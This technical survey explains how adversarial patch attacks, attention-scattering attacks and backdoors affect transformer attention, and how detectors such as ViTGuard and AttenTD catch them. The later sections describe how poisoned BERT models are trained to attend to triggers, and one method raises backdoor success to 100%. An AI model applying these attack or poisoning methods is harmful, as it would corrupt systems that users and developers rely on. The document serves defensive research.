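# Attention-based detection of adversarial inputs and robust attention designs for transformers

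## What is an attention map, and how are attacks and defences measured?

Attention-based defences protect transformers, the neural networks behind current chatbots and many image classifiers, against inputs altered to cause errors. A transformer splits its input into a sequence of pieces called tokens, and its attention layers compute how much information each token takes from every other token. Many attacks work partly by changing these amounts. One family of defences, called detectors, flags an input when its attention pattern differs too much from those of ordinary inputs. Another family, robust attention designs, changes the attention layers so that an altered token can do less harm to the result.

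### From tokens to attention weights

In text, a token is a word or part of a word. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to images with the Vision Transformer (ViT), which cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. For both text and images, the model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), adds information about its position, and passes the sequence through a stack of layers.

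Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, gave the transformer's attention layer its standard form. The layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys settle how much each token counts for each other token; the values carry the information that then flows between them. With all the queries stacked in a table $Q$, the keys in $K$ and the values in $V$, the layer computes

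$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V.$$

The product $QK^{T}$ contains one score for every pair of tokens, namely the dot product of one token's query with the other's key. The layer divides each score by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. If the entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance $d_k$, so longer keys mean larger scores, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish. Softmax itself turns the scores $s_1, s_2, \dots$ in a row into shares between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

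$$w_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}.$$

Take the phrase "rather dull film", with invented scores for the query of "film" and, to keep things small, values of one number each.

| Token | Score (after division) | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Attention weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rather | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 6 | 0.54 |
| dull | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| film | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 2 | 0.49 |

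The layer's output for "film" is the sum of the last column, about 1.7: an average of the three values, weighted by attention. Now suppose someone replaces "rather" with a word whose key gives a score of 3, and whose value is still 6. Its weight climbs from 0.09 to 0.67 and the output from 1.7 to 4.4. The exponential does most of the work here, since three extra points of score multiply a token's raw share by about 20. (Dividing all the scores by a number above 1, a "temperature", softens the jump, and some robust designs do just that.)

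Those three weights form one row of an attention map. The full map has a row for every token that receives information and a column for every token that supplies it, and the weights in each row add up to 1.

### Heads, layers and attention rollout

A layer normally runs several attention computations, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own matrices and therefore its own attention map, and the layer joins the heads' outputs. A small network called an MLP then processes each token separately. A residual connection around each of these two steps adds the step's input to its output, so each token keeps its earlier content. Many classifiers also add a CLS token, which corresponds to no word or patch. It collects information from the other tokens as they pass through the layers, and the classifier chooses the label from its final vector.

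ViT-Base has 12 layers with 12 heads each. It splits a 224 by 224 pixel image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which with the CLS token makes 197 tokens. Each attention map therefore holds 197 × 197 = 38,809 weights. A single image produces 144 maps, or about 5.6 million weights, so anyone building a detector has to summarise them.

Reading only the last layer's map is tempting, but by that depth every token's vector already mixes content from many others. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the mixture back to the input. They first average the heads in layer $l$ into a single map $W_l$. Because of the residual connection, the attention step takes vectors $V$ to $V+W_lV=(W_l+I)V$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, a table with 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. Halving the bracket makes the rows add up to 1 again,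 and multiplying across layers gives the rollout $R_l$:

$$A_l=0.5\,W_l+0.5\,I,\qquad R_1=A_1,\qquad R_l=A_lR_{l-1}.$$

*ViTGuard* (Sun, Nwodo and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a detector for ViT classifiers, uses the same method and keeps only the CLS token's row, because the label depends on that token alone.

The multiplication amounts to adding up paths, as *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) spells out for two layers. Imagine a CLS token and two patches, A and B. In layer 2, after the averaging with $I$, the CLS token takes 0.60 from itself, 0.35 from A and 0.05 from B. In layer 1, B had already supplied 0.15 of the CLS token's content, 0.40 of A's and 0.90 of its own. So B reaches the final CLS vector by three routes:

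$$0.60\times0.15+0.35\times0.40+0.05\times0.90=0.275.$$

The raw layer-2 map gives B a weight of 0.10. Rollout gives it nearly three times as much, mostly because A already contained a good deal of information from B before layer 2.

Attention scores can be a poor guide to which tokens affect a model's output. Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural, then blanked out the input tokens one at a time and measured how much the probability of the right answer changed. Across 2,000 sentences, these changes had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with the CLS token's raw attention in the final layer and 0.71 with rollout. They also tested a more realistic model, a pretrained language model fine-tuned for sentiment, using gradient-based importance scores for comparison. Both correlations were weak there, at 0.09 for raw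 attention and 0.13 for rollout.

Rollout summarises only the attention, but a real transformer block also contains normalisation steps and an MLP, as *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) points out. Rollout also does not depend on which class the model predicts, a limit that *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) contrasts with gradient-based methods. In models that generate text, each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, and Abnar and Zuidema warn that this biases rollout towards the start of the input unless corrected. These limits matter more for explanation than for detection, because a detector needs a quantity that differs between clean and attacked inputs, and a poor explanation of the model can still provide one.

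### What the attacker may change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong output. Attacks on classifiers differ from those on language models in what the attacker is allowed to change.

| Attack | What the attacker may change | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Norm-bounded | The whole image, by a small measured amount | A wrong label |
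| Patch | A small region of the image, without limit | A wrong label |
| Word substitution | Some words of a text, while the meaning stays | A wrong label, where a reader would keep the old one |
| Prompt injection | Data that a language model reads, such as a web page | The model follows the planted instruction in place of the user's task |
| Jailbreak | The attacker's own prompt | Output that the developer meant to prevent |

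A norm measures the size of a change. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the $L_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. Attackers with access to the model usually find the change by following gradients, computing which small adjustment to each pixel most increases the model's error. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many steps and after each one pulls the image back inside the permitted limit.

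Patch attackers use the same gradients but change far fewer pixels. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) let the attacker fill one of ViT's 196 patches, about 0.5% of the image, with any colours. Sun and colleagues allowed four patches out of 196, or about 2%.

An attacker cannot change text by arbitrarily small amounts and has to swap whole words or characters. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists this as a main difficulty for attacks on text, along with the need to preserve meaning. Somebody has to decide whether the new sentence still means the same as the original, and a lax rule makes the attack look stronger than it is.

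Prompt injection works because instructions and data reach a language model through the same channel, a property that NIST compares to an old weakness of databases. Anyone who controls a document that the model will read can therefore plant an instruction in it. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection, and calls it direct when a user overrides the application designer's instructions. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get past the developer's restrictions on the model's output. Neither attack has a correct label to check against, so a person or a program must judge each response, and success rates depend on that judge.

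### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the model's design and parameters. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about them and must either query the model and study its answers, or build the attack on a different model and hope it transfers. White-box attacks are much stronger. Sun and colleagues tested an undefended ViT that correctly labels 95.40% of clean images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. White-box PGD cut its accuracy to 0.05%. When they instead computed the perturbations on a separate convolutional network, with the same limit on their size, the ViT's accuracy was 34.10%.

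An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. NIST includes this knowledge in its definition of white-box, but papers on detectors often call attacks white-box even when they are not adaptive. In the main experiments on ViTGuard, the white-box attackers knew everything about the classifier but did not take the detector into account; a separate experiment gave them full knowledge of both. A high white-box score can therefore mean only that a detector catches attackers who are not trying to evade it. Several published detectors have later failed against adaptive attacks.

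### How to score a defence

A detector rejects suspicious inputs, so the user gets no answer. It can also reject legitimate inputs by mistake, and an attacker who only wants to block service may just need to trigger it. A model with a robust attention layer answers every input and is meant to answer correctly even under attack, but the layer can reduce accuracy on clean inputs.

The main measure for robust layers is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. The result depends on the attack. With every change capped at 0.03, the same undefended ViT scored 0.05% under PGD and 46.71% under FGSM. Robust accuracy is always an upper limit, because a stronger attack within the same rules may lower it.

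The fooling rate measures how often an attack succeeds. Gu and colleagues attack $P$ images that the models under comparison classify correctly, count the $Q$ images that a model then gets wrong, and report $Q/P$. Leaving out images that a model already misclassified keeps its ordinary mistakes from inflating the rate. If those images stay wrong under attack, a model with 95% clean accuracy and a fooling rate of 40% has a robust accuracy of $0.95\times0.60=57\%$. When a detector is used, only the errors that it misses count as fooling. The measure therefore works for both kinds of defence, provided that the detector's false alarms are reported too, because a detector that flags everything has a fooling rate of zero.

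Detectors usually give each input a suspicion score, and the system rejects inputs that score above a threshold the operator sets. The false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that score above the threshold, and the false negative rate is the share of attacked inputs that score below it. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives.

AUC is the area under the curve that plots the rate of detected attacks against the rate of false alarms at every threshold, so it doesn't require choosing one. It equals the chance that a random attacked input gets a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and scoring every attacked input above every clean one gives 1. Sun and colleagues compute AUC only on successful attacks, where the classifier labelled the original image correctly and the altered one incorrectly.

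AUC averages over all thresholds, so an operator can't use it to choose a threshold or to determine how well the detector works there. Suppose one detector ranks 98% of attacked inputs above every clean input and the remaining 2% below every clean input, while another ranks 2% of clean inputs above every attacked input and the remaining 98% below every attacked input. Both have an AUC of 0.98, but at a false positive rate of 1%, the first detects 98% of attacks and the second detects none.

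The detection threshold is usually set by how many false alarms an operator can tolerate. Sun and colleagues chose thresholds that give false positive rates of 1% and 5%. When attacks are rare, even a 1% rate can make most alarms false. If 100 of 100,000 inputs are attacks, a detector with a false positive rate of 1% and a false negative rate of 5% catches 95 attacks but also flags 999 clean inputs, so more than nine in ten of its alarms are false.

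## Do attacks change where a transformer attends?

Many attacks change where a transformer attends, but they do not always shift attention toward the altered tokens, and the change can be too small to detect in a single input. Patch attacks on image classifiers are a natural place to look for this change, because any token in an attention layer can send information to every other token. An attacker who raises the attention weights on one patch can therefore affect the model's representation of the whole image, even if the patch is in a corner.

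### One patch against two kinds of network

Gu and colleagues compared transformers with convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring pixels first and distant ones only in later layers. Training choices alone can change robustness a lot. When they added group normalisation to a small convolutional network that already used weight standardisation, a single patch's fooling rate rose from 51.3% to 71.1%. They therefore trained two pairs of models on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, using the same recipe within each pair. Each pair consisted of a ResNet, a standard convolutional network, and a DeiT, a ViT with a more data-efficient training method. DeiT-small has 22 million parameters and correctly labels 79.85% of clean images, while ResNet50 has 25 million and correctly labels 78.79%.

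The white-box attacker replaced a 16-by-16-pixel square, exactly aligned with one of DeiT's 196 tokens, and adjusted its colours over 10,000 gradient steps to increase the model's error. For comparison, Gu and colleagues damaged randomly chosen patches with 15 kinds of natural corruption at full strength. The table gives the fooling rates in percent.

| Model | 1 adversarial patch | 2 | 4 | 32 corrupted patches | 96 | 196 |
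|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 30.6 | 59.3 | 87.2 | 3.7 | 18.2 | 49.8 |
| DeiT-small | 61.5 | 95.4 | 100 | 1.8 | 7.4 | 38.9 |
| ResNet18 | 39.4 | 73.8 | 96.1 | 6.8 | 31.6 | 61.3 |
| DeiT-tiny | 63.3 | 95.8 | 100 | 6.4 | 14.6 | 55.9 |

A single adversarial patch fooled DeiT-small twice as often as ResNet50, but when half the image was corrupted, DeiT-small made fewer than half as many errors as ResNet50. Gu and colleagues attribute both results to attention. A transformer can give a damaged patch little weight and rely on the rest of the image, but an attacker can design a patch that receives a lot of weight. The gap between the models depends on the attack being confined to a small part of the image. When the attacker could change every pixel by up to about 3% of the pixel range, all four models tested failed every time.

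### Is attention the cause?

Comparisons with other architectures support that explanation. MLP-Mixer splits the image into patches as ViT does but combines them without attention. A single adversarial patch fooled it on 31.36% of images, about the same as ResNet50. Swin, a transformer that computes attention only within local windows, was about as robust as the convolutional networks, and LeViT, a hybrid of convolution and attention, fell in between. Gu and colleagues conjecture that one patch cannot dominate Swin's attention because it can influence attention only within its own window. Smoothing DeiT's attention also made the attack less effective.

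The patch's position also matters. When Gu and colleagues placed it at random, so that it usually covered parts of several tokens, the fooling rate on DeiT-small dropped from 61.5% to 47.9%. When they shifted a finished patch by exactly one token (16 pixels), it still fooled DeiT-tiny 29.15% of the time, but when they shifted it by one pixel, the rate was 2.54%. They took both results as evidence about attention, because an attacker who controls only part of a token has less influence on its key. But such an attacker also has less influence on the token's value, so any model that splits images into fixed patches might show the same pattern.

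MLP-Mixer provides a better test because it also splits the image into patches but has no attention. However, both MLP-Mixer and Swin differ from DeiT in other ways. Isolating the effect of attention would require holding the attention weights at their clean-image values while the adversarial patch changes everything else, which Gu and colleagues did not do. Their experiments make attention the most likely reason for DeiT's weakness, but they don't show how much of the damage comes from changes in attention.

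### How visible is the shift in a single image?

To compare DeiT-small with ResNet50, which has no attention weights, Gu and colleagues used gradient maps of how strongly each pixel affects the score of the correct class. The adversarial patch accounted for 1.98% of the total gradient in DeiT-small, nearly four times its share of the image area, and 0.42% in ResNet50.

The strongest pixel of the map lay inside the patch in 8.3% of DeiT-small cases and 0.17% of ResNet50 cases. The DeiT-small rate is about 16 times chance, so on average the patch clearly stands out. But a detector that looked for the attack at the map's peak would still miss it in more than 90% of cases.

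An attack can shift a measure on average and still be hard to detect, because clean images vary too. Suppose an attack raises a patch's share of some measure from 0.5% to 2% on average. If one in ten clean photographs contains a harmless patch with a 3% share, such as a face in a crowd, any threshold low enough to catch the typical attack also flags those photographs.

A gradient map also measures attention only indirectly. A patch can change the output through its value as well as its attention weights, and the gradient includes both effects. Gu and colleagues show attention rollout for some attacked images, in which the patch visibly gains weight, but they don't report how often this happens. The 8.3% is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector that reads attention weights directly would do.

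### Values and attention weights as two routes for an attack

Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, separated those two effects. Let $X$ hold the token vectors, $A$ the attention map that the layer computes from them, and $W_V$ the matrix that turns vectors into values. The layer's output is $AXW_V$. A small change to the patch alters both $A$ and $X$, and the product rule splits the effect in two:

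$$d(AXW_V)=(dA)\,XW_V+A\,(dX)\,W_V.$$

The first term is the change in where tokens attend, and the second is the change in what the patch passes on. In the first six layers of several ViT and DeiT models, the median ratio of the first term to the second was about 0.03 to 0.07, so the attention term was typically about 20 times smaller. PGD keeps only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so the larger term usually determines which way the pixel moves. An ordinary attack therefore works mostly through the values, almost as if the attention weights were fixed.

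The reason is softmax, because when a token's attention weight is $w$, a tiny increase in its score raises the weight at the rate $w(1-w)$, which is close to zero whenever $w$ is near 0 or 1. For example, if a patch has a weight of 0.001, raising its score by 1 brings the weight only to 0.0027, so the attacker gains almost nothing from the first step. Raising the score by 7 brings the weight to 0.52, but the gradient is small over the first part of that increase and gives little indication of the large gain that follows.

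Lovisotto and colleagues therefore propose Attention-Fool, an attack that targets the scores before softmax. It raises the average score between all queries and the patch's key, across all heads and layers, while also trying to make the model predict a wrong label. A variant raises only the score for the CLS token's query. They tested the attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images with one patch in the top left corner. The table gives robust accuracy in percent for the larger models, with the CLS variant. "384" marks models that take 384 by 384 pixel images, where the patch covers only 0.17% of the area.

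| Attack | ViT-B | ViT-B-384 | DeiT-B | DeiT-B-384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 86.4 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Patch-Fool's attention objective | 17.5 | 47.8 | 52.9 | 68.2 |
| Ordinary gradient attack | 3.1 | 13.2 | 16.8 | 41.7 |
| Attention-Fool | 0.1 | 1.9 | 13.1 | 40.6 |

Patch-Fool, an attack that Fu, Zhang and colleagues published in the same year, picks a patch that already receives a lot of attention in the clean image and increases its post-softmax attention weights. Lovisotto and colleagues attribute its weaker results to the flat regions of softmax. However, their test leaves out Patch-Fool's choice of patch and uses a different optimiser, so it compares the two objectives rather than the complete attacks.

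The gain from aiming an attack at attention varies widely. It is 11 points on ViT-B-384 but only 1 point on DeiT-B-384, and targeting all queries made the attack on DeiT-B slightly weaker. The ordinary attack alone cut ViT-B's accuracy from 85.0% to 3.1%, so attackers can evidently do great damage without aiming at attention. However, the table does not show how much the ordinary attack shifted attention.

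This seems to conflict with the findings of Gu and colleagues, who saw attention move to the patch under an ordinary gradient attack. The length of the attack may explain the difference. Gu and colleagues ran 10,000 steps, against 250 in the tests of Lovisotto and colleagues, and a weak effect on attention may add up over more steps. The ratio of 20 is also a median from a single natural image without any attack, so it describes the start of an attack better than its end.

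### When can one token capture the attention of all the others?

Lovisotto and colleagues also studied when a single token can take nearly all the attention. They generated random token vectors and measured how much an attacker had to change one of them for at least 95% of queries to give it a weight of 0.99 or more. The necessary change shrank as the vectors got longer, as the query and key matrices got larger, and as the average vector moved further from zero. When the average is far from zero, the queries form one cluster and the keys another, far away, so a single key moved towards the queries becomes the best match for almost all of them.

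Trained models tend to meet these conditions. In the first layer of DeiT-B, the largest factor by which the combined query and key matrices can stretch a vector was 0.80 before training and 175.28 after. The vectors in trained models are also long and usually not centred on zero.

The most direct evidence that misdirected attention can break a model comes from attacks on DETR, a transformer that finds and labels objects in photographs. Mean average precision (mAP) scores detectors from 0 to 100 on how well they label and locate objects. A DETR with a ResNet-101 front end scored 54.41 on 100 clean images. An ordinary attack with a patch of 64 by 64 pixels, less than 0.64% of the image, reduced the score to 31.76. A patch designed only to draw attention to itself in the first transformer layer, without regard to the model's output, reduced it to 2.05. Lovisotto and colleagues excluded boxes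 that mostly overlapped the patch, so the attack had suppressed detections elsewhere in the image. Across four versions of DETR and three patch sizes, the attention-only attack did more damage than the ordinary one in nine of twelve cases.

### Attacks that scatter attention

An attack can corrupt attention without drawing it to a token the attacker controls. In *Corrupting Attention*, Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) targeted the attention scores of tokens on detected objects by changing each pixel of the image by at most 8/255 of its range, too little for people to notice. They tried four ways of corrupting these scores in the last layer of the encoder, which relates regions of the image to one another. The table gives the mAP of DETR-R50, a 2020 version of the DETR object detector, on 5,000 images.

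| Target for the attention scores | mAP |
|---|---|
| Clean image | 42.1 |
| Random noise of the same size | 39.9 |
| Make all scores equal | 0.97 |
| Reverse their order | 1.28 |
| Move the peak to the least attended token and flatten the rest | 2.48 |
| Shuffle them among the tokens | 2.58 |

The objective did not include the detector's output, yet every version did more damage than AFOG, the strongest earlier attack with the same limits, which left an mAP of 4.1. AFOG targets the detections, and the encoder's attention collapses as a side effect. Jayasundara and colleagues also confirmed that attacking before softmax works better. When they aimed for equal attention weights after softmax, DETR-R50 kept an mAP of 7.96, compared with 0.97 when they attacked before softmax.

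They conclude that the weakness lies in the attention structure. The experiment does not fully establish this, because the perturbation also passes through the convolutional front end and the earlier layers, and it can corrupt the values along the way. Perturbations made for DETR-R50 also cut the score of DINO-R50, a detector that computes attention differently, from 49.2 to 12.19. Both detectors use the same type of front end, so some of the damage may arise there.

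For detection, the variety of targets matters more than the exact cause. Many detectors summarise a row of attention weights by its entropy,

$$H=-\sum_j w_j\log w_j,$$

which is zero when one token receives all the attention and highest when all tokens receive the same amount. A patch that captures attention lowers the entropy. Equal scores raise it to its maximum, and a perfect shuffle would leave it unchanged. The phrase "rather dull film" from the earlier example shows how that can happen. Replacing "rather" changed the three weights from 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24 to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Most of the attention now goes to a different word, but the entropy is 0.83 in both cases. A detector that only flags unusually concentrated attention would miss two of these three changes.

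### Attention in backdoored models

In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a trigger, such as a rare word, to some of the training examples, usually changes their labels to a chosen target, and trains the model on the modified data. The model then behaves normally unless the input contains the trigger.

Detecting a poisoned model is a different problem from detecting a perturbed input. An attacker who perturbs an input can't change the trained model, so the defender can measure that model's normal attention and look for departures from it. In a poisoned model, the attacker has already influenced the normal attention. The trigger can be a common word that would have no effect on an unpoisoned model, and clean test inputs never activate it. The defender often has to judge the model itself without knowing the trigger.

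Attention shifts when the trigger is present. In *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs*, Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2022) examined hundreds of sentiment classifiers based on BERT, a 2018 transformer language model. They looked for heads in which many tokens give their largest attention weight to the same token, and checked whether inserting the trigger moved that focus to the trigger. On IMDB film reviews, 79% of the poisoned models and 10% of the clean ones had at least one head whose focus moved from a strongly positive or negative word to the trigger. For heads that had focused on punctuation or special markers, the figures were 86% and 1%. Entropy in the affected heads fell on all four datasets.

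They then removed those heads to see whether the shift caused the errors. Accuracy on inputs with the trigger rose by about 22 to 32 percentage points, depending on the dataset. The backdoors had succeeded almost every time before the removal, so most of the errors remained. The test is rather imprecise because the removal also cut the residual connection around each head, but it suggests that the shifted heads account for a substantial part of the backdoor's effect and other parts of the model account for the rest.

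In *Attention-Enhancing Backdoor Attacks Against BERT-based Models*, Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2023) tested whether directing attention to the trigger makes a backdoor more effective. They added a term to the training objective that forces some heads to attend to the trigger. When the attacker could poison only 1% of the training data and had to leave all labels correct, this raised the success rate of a backdoor with a rare-word trigger from 21.8% to 100%.

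The same paper reports that average attention entropy in poisoned models was similar to that in clean models when the inputs did not contain the trigger. This is consistent with the earlier finding, because the poisoned model's attention looks normal until the trigger appears and then shifts sharply. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) repeats the analysis in almost the same words and does not add a second measurement.

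Averaging across all heads can hide even that sharp shift. In backdoored models without the extra training term, the trigger received an average attention weight of 0.125, compared with 0.042 in clean models, and the weights varied so much between heads that the two ranges overlapped. In the 1% of heads that attended to the trigger most, the average was 0.890 in backdoored models and 0.210 in clean ones, with hardly any spread.

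Finding those heads requires the trigger. The 2022 study proposed AttenTD, a detector that inserts thousands of neutral words into clean sentences one at a time, keeps those that flip the model's answers, and checks whether attention moves to them. It told poisoned models from clean ones with 94% to 97% accuracy when the triggers also came from a list of neutral words and characters. On the attention-enhanced backdoors of 2023, whose triggers included rare letter combinations, whole sentences and a biblical style, its accuracy was between 50% and 67%, where guessing gives 50%. These figures are rough because there were only 12 models for each type of attack. Lyu and colleagues attribute the failure to the fixed word list, which cannot produce complex or rare triggers. Those models probably had a strong attention signal that AttenTD could not activate.

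### Does a detector need attention to explain the model?

Researchers have long disagreed about whether attention weights explain a model's decisions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent text models, which read words in sequence and have a single attention layer on top. Attention weights often agreed poorly with other measures of which words mattered. For many inputs, Jain and Wallace could also find a very different set of weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. They argued that when two such different sets of weights fit the same prediction, neither can be taken as the reason for it.

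Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that nobody had shown a trained model would produce those alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights for one input at a time, separately from the rest of the network. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete models to make the same predictions with different attention, and found that the resulting weights guided a simpler classifier less well than the original ones did. They also pointed out that "explanation" has more than one meaning, and that attention may supply one of several plausible accounts of a decision without being the only faithful one.

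Like the limits of rollout, this dispute matters less for detection than for explanation. Detectors for prompt injection look for attention moving away from the original instruction, and this shift can help identify an attack without explaining it.

For detection, the correlation between attention shifts and attacks has to hold for single inputs, as the 8.3% figure illustrates, including clean inputs that are unusual. It also has to hold when the attack changes. Whether the shift causes the attack to succeed matters here, because an attacker can remove a shift that the attack does not need. If a patch can fool a classifier through its values alone, an attacker who knows about the detector can look for a patch that barely changes the attention weights. If the attack depends on redirecting attention, as it appears to for some versions of DETR, hiding the shift should also weaken the attack.

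## How do detectors read attention in image and text classifiers?

To detect that an attack has shifted attention, a detector must estimate where attention would have gone without the attack, because it has no access to the clean original. ViTGuard, by Sun and colleagues, builds an approximate clean copy of each image and compares the two. ARMRO, a defence against patch attacks, searches a single image for patches that receive unusually high attention. Neither method trains on attacked inputs. Protego (for image classifiers), Input-specific Attention Subnetworks (for text classifiers) and PIP (for models that answer questions about images) each train a classifier on both clean and attacked inputs. Unless stated otherwise, the attackers in the tests below did not account for the detector.

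### Comparing an image with its reconstruction

ViTGuard uses a masked autoencoder (MAE), a transformer that predicts missing patches of an image from the visible ones. Sun and colleagues trained it only on clean images. For each new image $x$, detection takes five steps:

1. Hide a random half of the patches.
2. Let the MAE predict the hidden patches, and put its predictions in the gaps. The result, $x'$, keeps half of the original patches.
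3. Run both $x$ and $x'$ through the classifier.
4. For each image, compute attention rollout up to a chosen layer $l$ and take the CLS token's row.
5. Measure the distance between the two rows, and reject the image if the distance exceeds a threshold:

$$d_{\text{attn}}(x,x')=\lVert \text{attn}_l(x)-\text{attn}_l(x')\rVert_2.$$

An attacker tunes a perturbation to the image as a whole, so replacing half of the image with ordinary content usually undoes part of the effect. Suppose the rows have only three entries. If the reconstruction changes them from 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, the distance is $\sqrt{0.16+0.04+0.04}\approx0.49$. On a clean image, the MAE restores roughly the original content, so the entries might change only from 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30 to 0.28, 0.41 and 0.31, a distance of about 0.02.

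Hiding half of the patches worked well. When Sun and colleagues hid three quarters, the MAE made more errors on clean images too, and detection mostly got worse. Choosing the patches at random also helped. When they hid the main object and left only the background visible, detection dropped sharply because the MAE had little to rebuild the object from.

The patch attacks altered only four of an image's 196 patches, and a random mask has an even chance of missing each one. Sun and colleagues therefore ran the MAE twice, on different halves of the image, so that it replaced every patch. For norm-bounded attacks, they ran it only once to save time. An operator can't know which attack to expect and so would have to run it twice on every image. That shouldn't hurt detection, since a second pass slightly raised the AUC for every norm-bounded attack Sun and colleagues tried on CIFAR-100.

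A second detector follows the same steps but compares the CLS token's vectors at layer $l$ instead of its attention. The two detectors can also work together, rejecting an image if either distance is too large.

No single layer was best for all attacks. Sun and colleagues chose the layer where the attention detector had the highest AUC on a validation set against FGSM, a simple one-step attack. This was the last layer for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the second for Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 64 by 64 pixel images in 200 classes. ViTGuard therefore needs some attacked images for setup, although the MAE never trains on them. The thresholds depend only on clean images and the accepted false positive rate.

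### What do attention and CLS vectors each catch?

The table gives the AUC of each detector on ViT-16, the ViT-Base classifier with 16-pixel patches. The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) searches for a change with a small $L_2$ norm that causes an error. The table also includes SGM, which transfers a perturbation from a convolutional network, and the patch attacks Patch-Fool and Attention-Fool.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: attention | CIFAR-10: CLS | CIFAR-100: attention | CIFAR-100: CLS | Tiny-ImageNet: attention | Tiny-ImageNet: CLS |
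|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.996 | 0.984 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| CW | 0.922 | 0.991 | 0.969 | 0.996 | 0.942 | 0.989 |
| SGM | 0.994 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.980 | 0.909 | 0.963 |
| Patch-Fool | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.994 | 0.780 |
| Attention-Fool | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.992 | 0.757 |

The attention detector does best on the two patch attacks, as expected, since both target attention. It does worst on CW on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and almost worst on CW on Tiny-ImageNet. A CW attacker has no reason to shift attention, and Lovisotto and colleagues found that small perturbations act mainly through the values. Such an attack can change the information the CLS token receives while barely changing which tokens it comes from. The CLS detector detects these attacks because any successful attack has to change the CLS vector by the last layer.

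The CLS detector did poorly on patch attacks only on Tiny-ImageNet, where it used the second layer. At that depth, the patch may not yet have had much effect on the CLS token. Sun and colleagues report that on ViT-16 the attention detector did better than the CLS detector against Patch-Fool at every layer, but their tests on other architectures suggest that the choice of layer matters. Those tests also used Tiny-ImageNet, but took the CLS vector from the classification head at the end of the network.

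| Attack | DeiT: attention | DeiT: CLS | CaiT: attention | CaiT: CLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.973 | 1.000 | 0.790 | 1.000 |
| CW | 0.872 | 0.999 | 0.723 | 1.000 |
| SGM | 0.845 | 0.990 | 0.709 | 0.981 |
| Patch-Fool | 0.896 | 0.998 | 0.687 | 0.901 |

Here the CLS detector outperforms the attention detector in every comparison, even against an attack that targets attention. CaiT, a deeper relative of ViT, is a particularly bad fit for the attention detector because it adds the CLS token only in its final layers. The detector takes its maps from the self-attention layers before that point, so those maps have no CLS row. Swin has no CLS token, so neither detector would work on it without changes.

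To separate attention's contribution to ViTGuard's success from the reconstruction's, Sun and colleagues kept the MAE and changed only what they compared between the original image and its reconstruction. On Tiny-ImageNet, comparing attention detected Patch-Fool with an AUC of 0.994, against 0.828 for the classifier's output probabilities and 0.668 for pixels, so attention adds information about patch attacks. For CW, output probabilities did slightly better than attention, at 0.946 against 0.942.

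Older detectors for convolutional networks had uneven results. One uses statistics of natural images and is trained on the same attack it will face. Its AUC was at least 0.998 for FGSM but only 0.53 to 0.56 for the patch attacks. Another compares the classifier's outputs before and after a generative network cleans the image. On Tiny-ImageNet with ViT-32 (32-pixel patches), it beat both ViTGuard detectors against both patch attacks. For Patch-Fool, its AUC was 0.967, compared with 0.931 for the attention detector.

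### Detection at a fixed false positive rate

The next table shows the share of successful attacks that the joint detector caught on Tiny-ImageNet, in percent.

| Attack | ViT-16, 1% false positives | ViT-16, 5% | ViT-32, 1% | ViT-32, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.9 | 100 | 99.9 | 100 |
| CW | 86.7 | 96.4 | 89.7 | 96.2 |
| Patch-Fool | 93.4 | 97.3 | 71.8 | 83.7 |
| SGM | 43.2 | 86.8 | 12.9 | 46.2 |

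On ViT-16, both detectors have an AUC above 0.9 for SGM, but together they miss more than half of these attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. Detection is better on the smaller images of CIFAR-10, at 87.0% for ViT-16 and 74.0% for ViT-32.

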